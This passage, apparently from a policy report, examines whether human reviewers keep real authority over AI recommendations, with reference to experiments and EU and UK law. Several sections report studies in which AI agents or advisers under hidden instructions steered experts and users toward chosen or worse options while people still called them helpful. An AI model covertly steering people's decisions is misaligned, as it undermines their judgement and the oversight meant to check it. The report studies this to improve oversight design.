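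The improvement comes from sorting the data afterwards, not from a live test, the models are old, and the participants estimated probabilities instead of deciding cases. But the result supports a simple design in which the office could have ordinary software choose the phrase from a tested probability, so that the language model doesn't set the tone.

### Effects on decisions

Showing people an AI's uncertainty seems to make their decisions slightly more accurate. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues asked 445 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. People did much better with the AI's prediction than without it, and a little better still when they also saw its uncertainty (p = 0.049). Their own confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, and they took no longer to decide.

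This was a favourable test because the researchers used the correct answers to tune and check the signal, which an office can't do with live cases. They say a weaker signal might not help. Even so, only seven of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty signal were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its prediction.

Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, found a similar limit. They asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in photographs. People were right 52% of the time with a ranked list of suggestions, and 57% of the time when each suggestion also had a probability and a coloured bar. Always picking the AI's first suggestion would have given 59%. In both studies, the signal brought people closer to the AI's accuracy but rarely past it. The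 participants had no information that the AI lacked, so the experiments don't show what a reviewer with knowledge of her own could do.

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2025) examined how confidence and explanations work together. More than 100 people predicted whether someone earned over $100,000. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw its probability, then its typical success rate for each answer, then an explanation of which facts had mattered most. The probability was enough to raise accuracy, mainly when the person was unsure and the AI was confident. Explanations didn't raise accuracy further, but they helped people identify which facts mattered and predict what the AI would do in other cases.

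The office might therefore want both confidence signals and explanations. A reviewer can use the system's confidence to help decide whether to follow a particular recommendation. She can also learn how the system works from its explanations, which should help when she later sees the kind of payslip it tends to misread.

### Why a few bands can work better than an exact score

Real reviewers may make worse decisions with an exact percentage than with a band such as "above 50%", even though the percentage contains more information and a perfectly rational reviewer would never do worse with it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing the percentage with a few bands, with limits chosen to produce the best decisions.

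Suppose a loan officer should approve any loan with more than a 50% chance of repayment, and her own reading of the application adds nothing to the AI's score. She doesn't realise this, and when an applicant makes a poor impression she mentally takes 15 points off. A score of 60% becomes 45%, and she refuses a loan she should have approved. If the screen shows only "above 50%", she has to assume a typical score for that band, perhaps 75%, so she takes off 15 points, gets 60% and approves the loan.

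The band works by hiding detail the officer would have misused. Dreyfuss and Hoong call the scores where a biased person and a rational one would decide differently "disagreement regions". Coarsening merges those scores with neighbouring ones where the two would agree. The designer needs to know only that the officer becomes more willing to approve as the score rises, not which bias she has.

They show that the best single cut-off is approximately the score at which someone relying on the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving. That score is a 50% chance that the applicant is entitled if wrongly refusing a benefit is as bad as wrongly paying it, and a 25% chance if wrongly refusing is three times as bad.

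Dreyfuss and Hoong compared ways of showing an AI score to 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications and earned a bonus for each correct decision. Some had no AI, some saw the exact score, and the others saw only whether the score was above 30%, 50% or 70%. Those with the 50% cut-off were four percentage points more accurate than those with the exact score and decided about 7% faster. They were also six points more accurate than those without AI. People shown the other two cut-offs did worse, so simplicity alone does not explain the gain.

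The four-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the specialists and a perfectly rational decision-maker, leaving about six points. In this experiment, people had no useful information beyond the AI's score, so the rational policy was to follow it. The bands helped the specialists do that, but the AI alone would still have been more accurate.

The same bands could lead a reviewer with useful information of her own to a worse decision. Suppose the AI system puts the chance that an applicant is entitled to payment at 55%, and a phone call gives her new evidence that favours refusal by 2 to 1. She should refuse if she sees the exact score, but if she sees only "above 50%", she might assume 75%, or 3 to 1 in favour of payment, and pay. The office could show the band first and let her open the exact figure after she has recorded what she learned, though nobody in these studies tested that arrangement.

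Bands also need a clear meaning. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process) (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs, suggests that people may not treat qualitative advice from an opaque algorithm as evidence of a known strength. The loan officer above reaches the right decision only because she guesses a sensible average. The office could print the band's record next to it, such as "Of the last 160 cases in this band, 144 were right."

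### Formats in professional use

The format of the display seems to matter less than where the designer sets the thresholds. In a second experiment, Marusich and colleagues showed 600 people the AI's uncertainty as a single value or a range, drawn with either a needle or dots. Neither choice significantly affected accuracy.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared decimals with traffic lights as ways to show an AI's uncertainty. The 104 participants, about half of them students, matched customers' emails to standard replies that an AI had ranked. The format made a significant difference on three of ten emails, and not always in the same direction.

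For one email, the top two replies had scores of 0.50 and 0.24, which some people saw as decimals and others saw as a yellow and a red light. With decimals, 51 of 53 people answered correctly, compared with 43 of 51 with lights. For another email, scores of 0.57 and 0.43 both became yellow lights, and 45 of 51 people with lights answered correctly, compared with 35 of 53 with decimals. Markus and colleagues suggest that the matching colours prompted people to consider both replies, while the red light in the first email may have put people off the right one. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because their paper is inconsistent about which emails the AI got wrong. Scores on the workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the two groups, so there was no measurable reduction in effort with lights.

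The best evidence from staff working in their own field is discouraging. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, published in October 2026, tested forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences with 12 ward managers and four nurses at a German hospital. A line showed the forecast, and a shaded band around it showed the range of likely values, with a wider band meaning more uncertainty.

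Participants were good at finding the days that needed action, with average scores of at least 0.94 out of 1. But they scored only between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked which days had the most or least uncertain forecasts. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its widest or narrowest, even though a note on the screen explained how to read it.

Participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale when the bands appeared. This would be a good result if the forecasts deserved less trust, but the study can't show whether they did because the researchers drew the bands by hand. Several participants asked what they were supposed to do with the information. One manager suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

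The researchers recommend trying colour-coded risk categories and written warnings instead, but they have not yet tested these with the same staff. A study of sixteen people at one hospital can't settle the question for other professions. It does show that before an office relies on a signal to prevent mistakes, the office should ask its reviewers to read the signal aloud and say what they would do about it.

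### What happens to the cases without a flag

The simplest signal is a flag on low-confidence cases. It shows reviewers where to be careful, but it also implies that they need not be careful with unflagged cases, which contain errors too.

Suppose the office flags every application below 80% confidence. In the earlier table, that covers 120 of the 400 applications, including 48 with wrong recommendations. The other 280 include 46 wrong recommendations. If reviewers catch 40% of errors without any flags, they catch about 38 of the 94. With flags, they might catch 60% of the errors in flagged cases but only 10% in the rest, because they read those more quickly. They would then catch about 33. Flagging would help them catch more errors overall only if they still caught more than about 19% of those in unflagged cases, roughly half their old rate.

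None of the experiments above measured this drop in attention directly, but two of them give reason to expect it. When Holstein and colleagues marked both kinds of uncertainty "very low", people moved 88% of the way to the AI's estimate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on the car's specifications. Participants who could see both assessments followed the AI's advice more often when the two agreed, but seeing them made no difference to people's decisions when the two disagreed.

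The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the AI more, but it reassured people anyway. Seeing the assessments conflict did not make them more careful. A flag based on tested confidence would be more informative than whether two assessments agree. In the office, 84% of unflagged recommendations are right, compared with 60% of flagged ones, so reviewers should spend less time on the unflagged ones, but there is a danger that they will stop checking them.

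The man with the severance pay would be in this group, because his refusal would have no flag even if a random check sent it to a reviewer. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists found cancers in cases the software had tagged "normal" because they were still willing to disagree with it.

An office can test whether its reviewers do the same by showing flags on a random half of the files. Other staff would then re-decide a sample of the unflagged cases from that half and similar high-confidence cases from the other half. If reviewers had caught far fewer errors in the first group than in the second, the office would have to subtract that loss from any benefit of the flags elsewhere.

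## Who settles the outcome in practice

A reviewer who skims an unflagged file still signs it and is recorded as the person who decided. Her signature shows that she had formal authority, but not whether she had effective authority (actual influence over the outcome). Counting the errors she catches doesn't show this either, because some questions, such as whether two flatmates live as a couple, may have no single right answer.

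### The reversal test

An office can test effective authority by asking how often the outcome would have changed if the AI system had recommended the opposite. Suppose three reviewers each decide the same 100 applications, of which 60 have a clear answer and 40 could reasonably be approved or refused.

| Reviewer | Decisions that match the recommendation | Outcomes that would change if the system recommended the opposite |
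|---|---|---|
| Decides before she sees the recommendation | 95 | 3 |
| Reads the rationale and follows it if it convinces her | 95 | 35 |
| Signs without reading | 100 | 100 |

The first reviewer usually agrees with the system because both reached the same answer from the same file. The second changes her decision in only five of the 60 clear cases, since a payslip or a missing document usually refutes the argument for the wrong side. She would change 30 of her decisions in the 40 open cases, where a good writer can make either side convincing. The third has no effective authority, yet all three agree with the system at almost the same rate.

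The test measures the system's influence on decisions, not their quality. If the system is very accurate, a reviewer who signs its recommendations without reading them will mostly sign correct decisions, so where there is a right answer, the office also has to ask whether her reliance is appropriate. The test can also understate the system's influence. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who approves the final choice from a shortlist that an AI system has already filtered and ranked. Reversing the final recommendation would not restore the candidates the recruiter never saw, so the test would miss the effect of the filtering.

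Nobody can decide the same case twice without remembering the first time, so researchers run the test on groups. They randomly assign which option the AI favours, A or B, and then calculate

effect = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when it favours B.

If a fair coin sets the AI's preference, people who ignore that preference will still match it half the time. The preference's effect is therefore twice the match rate minus one, so a match rate of 86% means an effect of 72 percentage points. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the AI suggests, the coin settles 72% of the decisions. The other 28% would have come out the same either way, and half of those match by chance.

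### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Those figures come from an experiment that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin published in October 2026 in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They recruited 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a policy or treatment. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), they wanted to check the assumption that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter.

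Each analyst spent about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advice service, and its board would consider the service worthwhile if it raised farms' productivity by about 3% to 4%. The analysts had to estimate the gain and recommend either extending the service to every farm or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes this final decision and the four analytical decisions that came before it, each of which had two defensible options.

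| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

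These choices are partly about values. For example, weighting by production makes the result depend mostly on the largest farms, which matters if the advice mainly helped small ones.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

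On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, an effect of 72 points (p < 0.001). Many probably had no prior opinion: in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it, 53 points more often than when the agent agreed with them.

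The agent's preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it (p = 0.069), and recommendations that contradicted the analyst's own estimate increased by 23 points (p = 0.110). Neither result was statistically significant. With only 50 people making one recommendation each, both results are compatible with no effect or with a substantial one.

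The agent could still influence the recommendation through the four earlier decisions, which helped determine whether the estimated gain reached the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on the coin flips for those four decisions were right for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The sample is too small to give the exact figure much weight, but an analyst can clearly make the last decision freely after the agent has settled most of what it depends on.

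The same can happen with a benefits claim. Suppose a waitress earned 1,500 a month for three months, then 1,700, 2,000 and 2,600 in the next three. The income limit is 2,000, but the rules refer only to "recent income" without specifying a period. Her average is 1,800 over six months and 2,100 over the last three, so whoever picks the period decides whether she qualifies. If the AI system has already filled in "average income: 2,100", a reviewer who compares that number with the limit can only reject the claim. The office should therefore apply the reversal test to each finding in a structured explanation, as well as to the recommendation.

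### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. According to KIberblick, analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

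This doesn't prove they were unaware of its influence. Someone asked why she weighted farms equally will normally give the reason, and may not think to add who suggested it. But a supervisor reading her explanation will find a competent professional argument, with no sign that a coin flip could have led her to argue the opposite.

Asking people whether the AI was helpful would not reveal the influence either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. The 233 participants considered everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. The hidden instruction multiplied the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios,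 86.8% of people whose adviser had the hidden instruction still called it helpful, as did 78.9% of those whose adviser also used established influence tactics. The figure for a neutral adviser was 97.5%.

### Persuasion and loss of authority

One could argue that the analysts lost nothing, because a competent decision-maker should change her mind after hearing a good argument. *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) takes a similar view of writing. It argues that the author is the person who can answer for a text, whoever or whatever helped produce it, and that AI does harm only when it erodes people's capacity to understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for the work. An analyst who can defend her choice of method would meet that standard.

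The reversal test can distinguish persuasion by the evidence from persuasion by whichever argument a reviewer happens to hear. If the evidence favours one side, an honest argument for the other will be weaker, and a reviewer who responds to evidence will resist it. Her decisions then depend on the case, and the test will show little influence. In the trial, honest arguments existed for both sides, but the analysts usually heard only one and tended to follow it. They may have understood that argument and still not have exercised much judgement, because they rarely weighed it against the opposing one. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or simply went along, and their data can't show which.

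Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake and may have been a sensible way to save time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation might accept the agent's preferences in return for far fewer serious flaws. But it would be choosing to let the agent settle the open questions, and it should not then present the result as a human expert's independent view.

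Expertise may protect people better against an AI agent's bad work than against its preference between defensible options. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) followed 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while the experts more often slowed down to examine the output. In the analyst trial, however, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. This may be because an expert can recognise an invalid method but has no error to find when both methods are valid. With 20 people in one study and 50 in the other, this explanation is only a guess.

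The analyst trial had no group with a human adviser, so it can't show that AI is especially persuasive. A human adviser might have had just as much influence, because people tend to stay close to the first figure or proposal they hear. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the agents largely denied the influence, while the students admitted it.

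### How far the trial's results reach

The coin flips make it very likely that the agent's preference caused the difference in choices, since nothing about the analysts could have determined which option the agent favoured. They don't stop researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results, which is why researchers register a plan in advance. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs only after the first 17 analysts had started.

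The delay hardly matters for the main result. Even if all 17 had followed the agent on every analytical decision, the other 33 would still have followed it on about 79%, an effect of 58 points. The prediction of recommendations from coin flips has weaker support because it was not one of the four quantities in the registered plan.

The effect might be larger or smaller in ordinary use. The researchers told the agent to take a side, and an agent without that instruction might describe both options. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. The study also used only one task, with synthetic data. A caseworker who has judged couples' claims for ten years may well have firmer opinions, but she may also have less than an hour to form one about a particular file.

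### Biased recommendations in résumé screening

A set of choices can be unfair even when each one is reasonable. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers used a separate group's ratings to select work histories of similar quality. They indicated each candidate's race through names and memberships in student or ethnic associations. All the candidates were men.

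Some rounds had no AI recommendation, and some had a neutral one. In others, a simulated AI favoured either white or non-white candidates, moderately or completely. The moderate bias was realistic. In rounds with white and Black candidates, it matched the roughly 83% preference for white candidates that the researchers had measured in three language models ranking résumés. They also tested the same bias in the opposite direction, as a reversal test.

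Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured either group, people followed the bias and chose that group up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no measurable difference in an exploratory analysis. People's opinion of the recommendations mattered, but some who considered them poor or unimportant were still influenced.

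Some participants took an implicit association test before the screening. This sorting task, common in workplace bias training, measures how quickly someone links two ideas, in this case race and status. Taking the test first could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%, a modest protection compared with the AI's influence.

An auditor who opened one of these files would find a qualified candidate and a defensible choice. The discrimination is visible only across many files, so an office that wants to find it must compare outcomes between groups, in the reviewers' final decisions as well as the system's recommendations.

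### When reviewers know that the advice comes from AI

People don't always defer to a machine more than to a colleague. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts assessed the same student work with the same suggested grades. The researchers told one group that the grades came from an AI algorithm and the other that they came from a human grader.

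When the suggested grade was harsher than the one experts would have given, they raised it more if they believed an AI had produced it. Parker suggests that they respected a colleague's severity as a professional judgement and felt freer to correct a machine. The researchers' "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger when the grade was labelled as AI-produced. Parker's article gives neither the number of participants nor the gap in marks, so it is hard to tell how much this would matter to a student.

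General practitioners have also discounted AI advice. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish doctors estimated the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis persuaded them less than an equally informative rapid test.

Both experiments suggest that the AI label can weaken a recommendation's influence, but people in the analyst trial who knew they were working with an AI still followed it most of the time. The difference in tasks may explain this. The graders and doctors made a single judgement in their own field, whereas the agent did much of the analysts' work and raised many of the questions itself. An analyst who rejected the agent's choice of method also had to decide what to do instead. Reviewers in a benefits office would probably show both reactions, readily correcting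 a recommendation that looks too harsh but leaving alone the findings it rests on.

An office could influence reviewers by hiding where a recommendation came from, but that would make them less cautious about harsh grades or refusals, and they need to know what they are checking. The office would do better to have reviewers record their own answers before seeing the recommendation, at least on a sample of files, and then measure how far they change them.

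### Blame without control

Formal authority usually determines whom an organisation blames. If the benefits office wrongly refuses the family facing eviction, an inquiry will find the reviewer's name on the refusal. She may have had only a few minutes for the file, and the system may have been right in nearly every similar case. Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that a reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on her own judgement in the time she has. A reviewer without these is responsible for an outcome she could hardly have changed.

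The opposite failure is that nobody is responsible. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay on this "responsibility gap" in science, where heavy reliance on AI agents may make it unclear who must answer for fabricated or biased results. A signature formally assigns responsibility, but it closes the gap in practice only if the person who signs could have found the problem and stopped the decision.

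Expected blame can also change the decision itself. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a refusal is wrong. If she cares only about being right, she should override it. But if she follows the system and is wrong, she can say that she relied on the approved tool, while if she overrides it and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone. Let *k* be how many times worse the second kind of blame is for her. She protects herself best by overriding only when the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds

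*k* / (*k* + 1).

With equal blame, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, the threshold is 75%, and she signs a refusal that she believes is probably wrong. This calculation describes incentives, and the real value of *k* will depend on the office and on how courts and managers treat each kind of mistake. It could be below one if, for example, newspapers have just reported on families evicted because of a computer error, since following the system may then be riskier for her than overriding it.

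Office procedures can have the same effect without anybody mentioning blame. If every override requires a written reason and 20 minutes of a supervisor's time, while agreement takes one click, the reviewer keeps the full right to override but uses it less. Arthur Sidney calls the gradual transfer of practical authority "authority drift" in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026). Sidney argues that meaningful control requires a responsible person or body that receives the relevant information, has the authority and means to intervene, and keeps that capacity as systems and vendors change.

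An office can use the reversal test to assign responsibility more fairly. If outcomes in one kind of case nearly always follow the system's output, the people who chose the system, wrote its instructions and set the time allowed per file should share responsibility for those outcomes with the reviewer.

### Many reviewers, one system

When several reviewers use the same AI system, it can make their decisions more similar. The analyst trial doesn't show this directly, because a separate coin flip for each person determined which option the agent preferred, so its preferences were spread evenly between the options. In ordinary use, the agent may have the same preference for everyone. According to KIberblick, an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

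Suppose the benefits office has 12 reviewers, and on borderline cases each is equally likely to decide that two flatmates are or are not a couple. Any two reviewers will agree on such a case half the time. The office then introduces a system that leans towards "couple", and each reviewer follows it 86% of the time, independently of the others. Any two reviewers now agree on about 76% of these cases (0.86² + 0.14²).

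This is partly an improvement. Previously, whether an applicant counted as part of a couple depended on who handled the file, and nobody could justify that to the applicant who lost. But the new consistency comes from a preference that perhaps no legislator or manager chose. If the office wants all borderline cases treated alike, it can write and publish a rule that applicants can challenge.

Agreement between reviewers also becomes weaker evidence that a decision is right. An applicant who appealed to a second reviewer used to have a 50% chance of a different answer on a borderline case. If the first reviewer followed the system and the second sees the same recommendation, the chance falls to 14%. The applicant will hear that two professionals examined the case and agreed, though both may have taken their answer from the system. 凤凰网 reports that the analyst trial's researchers warn of such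 false consensus where many teams use one model, including in work on AI safety. Reviewers who share a system's errors cannot correct them in each other's decisions, so a misreading of severance pay could survive every level of review.

Buying a second system from another vendor might help, but only if the two differ in their conclusions and not just in how they reach them. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested coding agents that researchers had told to look for the defensible analysis that best supported a given hypothesis. The agents' changes to their modelling choices were almost uncorrelated across 193 decisions (*r* = −0.06). One agent's numerical estimates hardly moved, yet its written conclusions followed the instruction almost completely. Two benefits systems with the same slanted instructions could likewise give different reasons for refusing the same claim.

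A shared system also lets outcomes change quickly without anyone deciding to change them. If an update made the system lean towards treating borderline pairs as flatmates instead of couples, and reviewers followed it as before, the share that the office treats as couples would fall from 86% to 14%, even though the law and the staff signing the decisions had stayed the same.

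## What the law counts as human review

Data protection law in the EU and the UK has special rules for significant decisions that a machine takes alone, and a person's signature is not enough to avoid them. An applicant's rights can therefore depend on whether a person took the decision, which a court may have to determine. Researchers can use randomised experiments to measure how much a recommendation influences a group of decisions, but a court usually has only the file and signature from a single refusal.

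### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

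Europe's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Otherwise, organisations could easily avoid Article 22 by having someone glance at each file. If a reviewer approves every score the software produces, the decisions still count as automated.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but kept the weighting behind it secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German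 court had found that banks refused almost all applicants whose scores were too low.

The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not have explained it because it lacked the information.

The judgment comes close to a test of effective authority, because it depends on how strongly the lender draws on the score and not on whose name is on the refusal. But the evidence before the Court was a rate of agreement, which doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the cases carefully. The case also involved two separate organisations, so it doesn't settle whether a recommendation counts as the decision when reviewers in the same benefits office draw strongly on it. That arrangement would make Article 22 just as easy to avoid.

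Rijo also describes a February 2025 ruling, in case C-203/22, on what people can learn about an automated decision. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A rationale would probably not be enough if it justified a refusal well but omitted what led the system to recommend refusal.

Article 22 is easiest to enforce when nobody reviewed the decision at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber has appealed. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). She did not say how thorough that review needed to be.

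The European Commission has proposed changes that would weaken Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise between member states left out these changes.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK now allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation gives people certain safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought the change into force on 5 February 2026, and the old rules still apply to decisions made before that date.

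The British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. An organisation that takes a significant decision this way must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. The articles do not define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of case meet the test.

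The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gives its own interpretation in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For a person's involvement to count, they should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
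- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and organisations to record how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. This guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

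On the ICO's reading, all 600 applications that the benefits office's AI system closes each week are solely automated decisions. This includes the 30 that auditors reopen, because the ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks and requires a person's involvement before the decision takes effect. A British office could still close these applications automatically if it offered the four safeguards and the files contained no sensitive data. An office in the EU would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, most likely a national law that authorises automated benefit decisions.

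The draft also distinguishes decisions from the automatic application of a rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's rule on which payment cards it accepts. Comparing an applicant's income with a fixed limit looks like applying a rule. But deciding whether severance pay counts as income, or which months are "recent", requires the system to evaluate the person's circumstances. If the system also makes these choices, the office can't treat it as only applying a rule.

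Hospitals may face the stricter conditions. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives an example of automated decision-making in a hospital, where a system sorts incoming patients by urgency without meaningful human involvement. The skin-lesion software DERM seems to do something similar with health data when it releases someone from the urgent cancer pathway and no clinician looks at the case. A hospital that used DERM this way would probably need explicit consent or a legal basis that meets the law's public-interest condition.

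Many organisations misjudge whether their reviewers are involved enough. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports. Many of them had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

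### Fewer rights when a person reviews the case

For the 400 applications that reach reviewers, the British rules remove the four safeguards if the review counts as meaningful, even if the AI system strongly influenced the outcome. If the system alone refuses the family facing eviction, they can demand that a person look at their case. They may have no such right under data protection law if a reviewer spent ten minutes on the file and followed a persuasive rationale, although they may be able to appeal under benefits law.

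Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty in English public law can partly fill this gap. A public authority must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for its decision. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, the education secretary ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered that the minister had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

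Huq proposes that when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include checking both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. The benefits office would then need to know how often its system misreads payslips before relying on one of the system's refusals.

The duty is fairly weak, however. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI puts important rights at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because a system's reliability becomes more central to a rational decision as the authority relies on the system more. An office that had never measured its system's errors would have a weak case under either approach.

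### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. The Article further requires that they can stay aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much, which it calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

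These rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products such as medical devices. A benefits office would normally fall under the earlier date, and much diagnostic software under the later one.

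Article 14 does not require a person to approve each ordinary decision, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. For other systems, even if a developer provides an override button and a warning about automation bias, reviewers could still follow most of the wrong recommendations, as participants in several experiments did.

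### Cigna's 1.2 seconds a claim

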